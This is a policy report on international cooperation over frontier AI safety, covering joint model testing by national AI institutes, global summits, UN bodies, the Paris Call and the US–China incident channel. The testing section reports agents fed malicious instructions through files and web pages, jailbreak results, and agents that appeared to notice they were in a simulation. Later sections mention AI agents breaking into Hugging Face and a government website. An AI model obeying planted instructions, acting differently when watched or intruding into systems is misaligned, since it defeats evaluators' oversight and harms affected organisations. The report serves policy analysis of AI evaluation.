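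The San Francisco Declaration fits the theory a little better, because a smaller group agreed on a more specific text. But the ten made no commitment that would reduce their industries' sales. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the June statement, which has the most signatories, as a commitment to pro-growth policy. That statement is about a different subject, so its wide support cannot show that a larger group weakened an export control.

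Members also have little to gain from accepting stricter duties, because membership does not exempt them from American chip controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration the same day the Commerce Department announced its new licence requirement for chips sent there, a rule that also affects two other signatories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only preapproved entities, and that Israeli chip designers without prior approval face immediate disruption. Heidlage and Kolluru had expected members to get some relief from export controls, as the countries that joined the controls on Russia did.

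## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

The network of national AI institutes and Pax Silica are both based on non-binding texts, but only the network has published test results and methods that outsiders can check.

### The members and the change of name

Ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. Most have no power to stop a company releasing a model. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it also enforces EU rules on general-purpose models.

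The US institute chaired the network at first. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to changing priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* places the change in a wider trend. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

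A more technical name probably appealed because the Trump administration distrusts international AI rules, though the announcement does not give this reason. The United States has stayed in the network. The U.S. institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent, the standards agency NIST (2026), said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three joint exercises the network had published by October 2026.

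| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Moonshot testing software; guides for human graders |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | Inspect testing software; cybersecurity tests |
| United States | 1 | 1 | Test of one model in 14 languages |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Translation; repeat tests in Japanese |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Repeat tests in Mandarin |
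| France | 0 | 1 | Its own cybersecurity benchmark |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Comparison of models of different sizes |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | Cybersecurity tests of agents |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Analysis of Cantonese and Farsi answers |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | New fraud tasks; analysis of Kiswahili answers |

Singapore and the United Kingdom led all three exercises, which fits the prediction that one or two institutes would produce most of the methods. The reports may overstate the two countries' share of the work, because reports can describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. A zero in the table means only that the reports mention no such role.

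### The 2024 pilot: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare their methods, not learn anything new about the model.

Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers on school maths problems, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers to find out why their scores differed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to extract its final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

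A reading test produced a larger gap that had nothing to do with errors. It included questions that the text could not answer, to see whether the model would invent something. The teams used the F1 score, which combines precision (P, how much of what the model gives is correct) and recall (R, how much of the correct answer it gives):

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The United States measured 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones.

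If governments set the threshold on a test of dangerous abilities at a score of 80, the same model would exceed it when tested in Washington but not in London. An institute that makes less effort to draw out a model's abilities will tend to find the model safer, so governments can accept one another's results only if they agree on how much effort to make.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

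Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, and the network published its first results at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated more than 6,000 of the prompts for the exercise.

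A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Institute staff who knew the language then graded the answers, and their grade counted if the two differed. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, without saying which was which. Results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

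The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and the disagreement rate exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge treated the warning as sufficient, but the human graders did not.

Some disagreements came from differences in law and culture. Canadian graders assessed the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid under Canadian law. An answer graded "unsafe" in one country may therefore not be graded the same way in another. The figures come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few graders.

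In a separate cybersecurity test, the United Kingdom ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Members agreed on the software and instructions beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) says this saved members time reconciling results, which they had needed to do in the pilot.

### Testing AI agents

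Nine members, all but the United States, took part in the exercise published in July 2025. It tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

Some tasks explicitly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but led it to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third kind was risky because it was ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone when several contacts had the same name.

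In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one, well below the rates for conversations in the previous exercise. But not every failure caused harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and it could fail an ambiguous task because it was unable to operate the tools. In English, roughly 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure.

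Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge's developer claims support only for English, which may partly explain this. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders counted this as a failure, but the AI judges sometimes did not. In at least seven English cases, agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in real use.

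The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests on two other models. They varied one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Chance also had a large effect. On a benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 39. A single attempt can therefore miss something a model can do. Five attempts removed much of this uncertainty, and ten were little better.

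### Common methods published in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, but two members have followed up on the agent tests. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint evaluation with its South Korean counterpart of how agents expose sensitive data in ordinary use, without an attack.

The network as a whole has turned to written guidance. In February its members announced agreement on principles concerning reproducibility, transparency and the objective of a test, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They completed their first best-practice document around the time of a later meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it explains how to:

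- define the purpose of a test and choose suitable benchmarks
- keep settings and scoring comparable
- refine the instructions until the model shows what it can do
- keep records and find errors

These points cover the problems that the pilot exposed, including the difference in effort on the reading test. The guidance is for independent evaluators, and governments do not have to use it. Members plan to work next on methods for testing agents.

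### Who can test a model before its release

The models named in the joint exercises were already public. An institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and usually gets it through a voluntary agreement. The US institute signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Earlier that year, the American and British governments had agreed that their institutes would work together on tests.

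In September 2025, OpenAI described what this access allowed. The US institute had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and learned how it was built. When it later tested the released product, it found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. The British institute examined safeguards against biological misuse in the same product and in GPT-5. OpenAI let it use unreleased versions of the safeguards and switch some protections off, and the institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. A tester with only the public product would have had trouble telling which layer of protection had failed. The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the arrangement worked.

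Early access to a model does not give an institute influence over later decisions about it, as Britain found when the US government restricted Fable 5. The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 discussed concerned using such models, not testing them.

Most members of the network lack comparable access, partly because membership gives them no right to it. The leading developers are mostly American, and each additional tester takes up their staff time and increases the risk of a leak. An institute that cannot run demanding tests also has little to offer developers in return. Two institutes can agree to share work, as the British and Canadian ones have, but neither can pass on an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.

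Evaluators without access to a model before its release can influence its later use but not the decision to release it. Adan and colleagues found this limit among African benchmarking projects, none of which documented such access.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

The exercises are good evidence that ten institutes with very different resources can run tests together, find out why their results differ and agree on better methods. They don't show that a government will act on a bad result, because the network designed them to avoid that question. In its summary of the 2025 language and cybersecurity tests, the network warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release. The report on agents does not name the models that failed more than half of its tasks, so regulators and customers cannot tell from it which products to avoid.

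In a 2026 paper on testing with limited resources, France's institute, a member of the network, advised evaluators to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. None of the three exercises was tied to such a decision. A joint test of an unreleased model would show much more about whether governments can act together if they agreed in advance how to respond to the results.

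### Keeping the network small or adding members

One argument for a small network is secrecy. The pilot teams resolved their differences by sharing their code and the model's full answers. This was harmless for school maths, but similar records from a test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. The Canadian institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks.

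A small group can also be more skilled and work faster. Only a few members have regularly run the models, and three institutes finished the pilot in about two months with weekly meetings. An institute with a few weeks to examine a model before launch cannot wait for ten others to translate the questions and agree on how to grade the answers.

The most concrete reason to add members is language expertise. The network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute, and these were two of the three languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. More native speakers could find the judges' errors, though that alone would not fix the judges. They could also write tasks that reflect local risks, as Kenya did with its ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

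Wider membership could also increase trust in the results and encourage more countries to use them. But Adan and colleagues warn that participation without control can leave newcomers dependent on the leaders. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and graded them by its own rules, although the records do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead part of an exercise and be free to publish its findings. These conditions would be easy to meet with models anyone can download, but much harder with unreleased ones.

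The network, which the Paris Call of November 2026 supports, can also get help from other countries without admitting them as members. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an event, attended by observers from the network, where more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks. Such events can provide language skills and local knowledge for testing public products without requiring anyone to share an unreleased model.

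## Small coalitions, broad forums and the US–China channel compared

Since 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI safety in groups ranging from two states to all members of the United Nations. The main venues are a series of AI summits, several UN bodies, the French-led Paris Call and direct talks between the United States and China.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but they set no rules for developers. In more practical steps that week, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, and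 the participants backed an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that included plans to work out which model capabilities would pose severe risks. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish before the next summit a plan for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below their own limits.

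The deadline makes part of this promise easy to check. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published plans shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, which suggests the deadline mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Seoul, so the promise probably had less effect on them. But a published plan is weak evidence of safety when the company chooses its own limits.

The Paris summit attracted more signatories to a vaguer text. According to TV3's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, 61 states, including China and India, gave priority to open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text said too little about national security and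 how global governance would work in practice.

More than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, backed the declaration from the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but it contained no binding commitments. The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised this in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. CeSIA wants an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency that would set common red lines and check that states and companies respect them. It also points to a declaration in which 145 professors at German universities asked for binding safety rules.

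Support for the summit texts thus grew while they contained less about frontier risk, as the theory of group size predicts. But the subject also changed because France and India, as hosts, wanted summits about using AI and sharing its benefits, and the United States elected a government that distrusted international AI rules. A summit of 28 countries in 2026 might have produced a text with equally little about frontier risk.

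### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental discussion called the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly took another eleven months to settle the terms, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but do not recommend policies. The Dialogue is a place to exchange experience, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

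The Assembly approved the panel's membership in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. By late September, two years after members agreed to create it, the panel, with Bengio as a co-chair, had issued its first thematic brief, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Two years would be too long to wait for a warning about a dangerous model, but an assessment of evidence can still be useful after that time, especially to governments that have no testing institute.

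Chatham House argues that the UN lacks the enforcement power, speed and technical capacity to govern AI, and that its search for consensus tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing members will accept. It blames much of the deadlock on the two leading powers. Washington prefers to regulate its own companies, if at all, while Beijing cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. These objections apply more to a UN treaty with verification than to a scientific panel, which needs no inspections.

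The Security Council has only 15 members but can bind every UN member, though any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. It first discussed AI in 2023, and France convened a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)).

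The governments disagreed about the remedy. Britain and France wanted international rules or standards, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, his adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council to focus on sharing best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. The meeting does not appear to have led to a resolution, and the United States could veto any that imposed rules on developers.

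### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published their statement on controlling frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries supporting it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 20 countries and the European Commission. The counts probably differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

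The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not define those thresholds or create the institution. So although the coalition was free to act without the United States and China, it mainly used that freedom to ask the UN, which includes both, to do more.

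### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and developers signed. Its three commitments concern testing, responsibility and warnings.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks and test results. Under the text, the network of national institutes would help make results comparable.

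The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation. Developers agree to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments recognise a need for clear law on who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

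Governments and companies promise to share information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and to support rapid alerts. Governments will also offer whistleblowers confidential channels. But the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet decided who would send alerts to whom, or how quickly.

Several other promises have similar loopholes. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could plausibly claim that it already does this.

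Official lists differ on who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it left out Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch list may include late signatories, or it may wrongly include states that only took part in the meeting. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part, but so did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose government did not sign. No later official list appears to have resolved the difference by early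 December.

Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese government also did not sign. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which date from two and a half years earlier, so the Paris Call has a narrower industry base. It also contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French government's statement. The Canadian technology site BetaKit thought it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the two leading AI powers.

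The criticism of the Paris Call's enforcement is fair, though the call could still help if governments write its promises into national law. Britain plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, but Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, which may make a common framework harder to agree on. By early December the Paris Call was less than four weeks old, so it was too early to judge whether its signatories would keep their promises.

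### The US–China incident channel

The US–China channel, the smallest of these forums, has moved the most slowly. American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at length in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and authorised further talks. The US sent a large delegation to Switzerland for those talks in 2024. The Chinese side treated the fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

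Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the incoming Trump team showed little interest in continuing the talks with China. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing in May, discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

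At a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. Trump said he did not want to share American technology because the United States was ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). An incident channel is compatible with this position because a government can warn a rival about an escaped AI agent without explaining how to build one.

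In mid-November, Bessent said the two countries were still creating a direct channel for prompt notification, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If that happens, the United States will be discussing test methods with China while most members of the institute network have no access to unreleased American models.

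Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump named AI, farm products and energy as fields for wider cooperation (24 часа's *Доналд Тръмп*). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

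Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still talked about AI safety. In 2024, a dispute over export controls dominated the talks in Switzerland. Export controls and AI safety may now be easier to discuss separately, though one friendly summit is little evidence of that.

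Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the threshold is low, officials would receive many warnings and might expose weaknesses, but if it is high, a warning could come too late to prevent the damage.

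A telephone line between Washington and Beijing would be of limited use if both governments learned of an AI incident from the news. Neither yet receives the information it would need, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the voluntary agreement that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. The US federal testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies and has no single specialised institute.

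### How much the size of the group explains

The table leaves out the EU and counts time from the earliest clear public starting point.

| Text or agreement | States | Time taken | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 5 months from the announcement of the summit | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | 6 months from Bletchley | Signed | Did not sign |
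| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 | 9 months from Seoul | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN terms for the panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | All 193 members, without a vote | 11 months from the decision to create them | Later opposed the panel's membership | Accepted |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 | 12 months from Paris | Signed | Signed |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 | No public starting date | Did not sign | Did not sign |
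| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | 2 | 34 months from Woodside | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 at first | 7 weeks from the Finnish–Norwegian call | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Having few parties did not by itself make agreement quick. The United States and China needed almost three years to agree on a channel, while six friendly governments and ten companies agreed on a much longer text within weeks. The Paris Call could move fast because governments that disliked it stayed away, but a US–China channel requires both governments to take part.

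The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a forum's size because the forums had different aims. A scientific panel should take longer than a declaration, and a channel for warnings needs technical arrangements that a statement of principles does not. The forums were also not independent of one another. Canada, Norway and the Netherlands signed both autumn texts, and the Paris Call explicitly builds on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Finnish–Norwegian call. The same alarming events, including Mythos and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, encouraged several of these efforts.

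Counting texts also favours whoever publishes the most. Speed of response to incidents would be a better measure. On 23 September, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. It is unclear when his government first knew or whom it warned, and without such details for many incidents, nobody can say whether a forum has made warnings faster.

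### Who is left out

The main objection to small groups is that they make rules for people who have no say in them. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, among them the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly poorer countries, had taken part in none of them. Only the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them.

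The newer coalitions have reduced this gap only a little. Kenya and South Africa were the only two of Africa's 54 states to sign the Finnish–Norwegian call. None of the six states on the shorter list for the Paris Call is in Africa or Latin America. The summits in Paris and New Delhi reached many more countries, but their texts placed the lightest demands on developers.

Attendance is a crude measure of influence, because a country can sign a declaration that others wrote or shape one without signing it. But exclusion also has practical drawbacks, because people use frontier models in countries that no coalition has consulted, and officials there may be the first to see a new kind of fraud or attack. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, including between a few countries and the rest of the world. His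 company publishes open models, so it has an interest in this view, but many governments share the concern.

China has made the objection part of its foreign policy. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Many states are receptive to this message. More than 140 sponsored a Chinese UN resolution in 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

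China also has an interest in this argument, because some of the groups it criticises help to keep advanced chips and machines from Chinese companies. It also holds bilateral talks with Washington, which exclude every other country. But China's motives do not refute its objection that most countries are missing from these groups.

### Whether others join later

Defenders of small groups reply that a few states can start an arrangement and let others join once it works. The spread of the OECD's AI principles seems to support them. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI, and a month later the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. But these principles were broad and voluntary, so governments could accept them without changing much.

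The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a harder test. The G7 created it in 1989, and within a year it had issued 40 recommendations for laws and bank supervision. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to them, although most had no part in writing the originals. They did so partly because of the recommendations' merits and partly under pressure. In 2000 the group began publishing lists of jurisdictions it considered uncooperative, and banks elsewhere treated business with them as riskier. By late 2006, all the listed jurisdictions had made enough changes to be removed.

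In 2022 the group reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. Countries that adopt rules later can therefore change their laws without solving the problem. Later adoption also doesn't resolve the complaint about legitimacy, because these countries largely accept rules that others wrote.

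The task force could spread its rules because its members controlled access to the world's main financial centres. Nobody loses access to frontier models or AI chips by staying out of the Paris Call. The United States could threaten to cut off that access more easily than any other state, but it has not signed the Call.

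## Which AI questions suit a small group

Experts who propose ways to govern AI disagree about which states should act first. Some would begin with democracies led by the United States, some with middle powers, and some with the United States and China together. No government has put any of these proposals into practice, so whether their division of the work would last is untested.

### Coalitions led by the United States

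At the G7 lunch in Evian, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both asked for a US-led group of democracies. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models (controlling who can use them and how), exclude China from trade in chips and critical components, and work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community", as Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes him.

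Members would gain access to American models and chips, and China would not. But five days before the lunch, the US government cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". They would want protection against another cutoff, but accounts of the lunch mention none. Both companies have a commercial interest in a coalition that brings them allied customers and holds back Chinese competitors.

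Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum that would set standards for testing models, analyse their risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. At Evian he spoke of "globally accepted" standards. Two weeks later, in a newspaper article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he called the forum "US-led" and added that it would reward countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" with access to the technology. China could in principle qualify, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one of the bodies he used as a model for the forum, worked while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

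Altman left enforcement open. SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and companies are obliged to follow them.

### Partnerships of middle powers

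*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. These countries have considerable talent, data and computing power but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the resulting models, possibly in proportion to what they put in. Other countries could take part as research partners without becoming founders.

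The incentive for the partnership is independence from American and Chinese models. A country that relies on them can lose access, and one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. But the partnership would start far behind. In October 2025, the recorded AI computing power of the G7 members other than the United States equaled 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the American total of 1,079,000. China had 231,000. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but American companies are expanding too. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025.

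They also acknowledge that the plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The group is meant to reduce dependence on the United States, but it would still need the United States for much of this hardware.

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, makes a similar proposal to the G7 on behalf of the T7, its network of think tanks. They would start with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research, so that members could build trust before they paid for joint model development. Their proposal offers outsiders more than the blueprint does, including investment in poorer countries, partnerships with AI laboratories and coordination with the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Charles Martinet and José-Ignacio Torreblanca contributed to both proposals, so the proposals' agreement is weaker evidence than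 it would be from separate teams.

### Certification backed by trade restrictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each government regulate its own developers and that an International AI Organization certify the governments. The organization would check whether a country's laws meet minimum standards and whether its regulators can enforce them. For example, a country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic steps of arithmetic) and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

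Certified countries would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Normally, states have to find the political will to punish each violation, and each would prefer that others bore the cost. Under this design, the punishment would already be in domestic law, and a government that spared a trading partner would risk losing its own certification. But fewer states might sign such a demanding agreement, and if one important market left, others might follow.

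Outsiders could join by meeting the standards. The organisation would offer to monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it.

### An agreement that begins with the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that building such systems before researchers know how to control them could plausibly cause human extinction.

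The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much compute. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

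Other states could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions or efforts to disrupt dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this agreement does not exist, and they list its drawbacks, which include giving up the American lead.

### Five questions to ask about an issue

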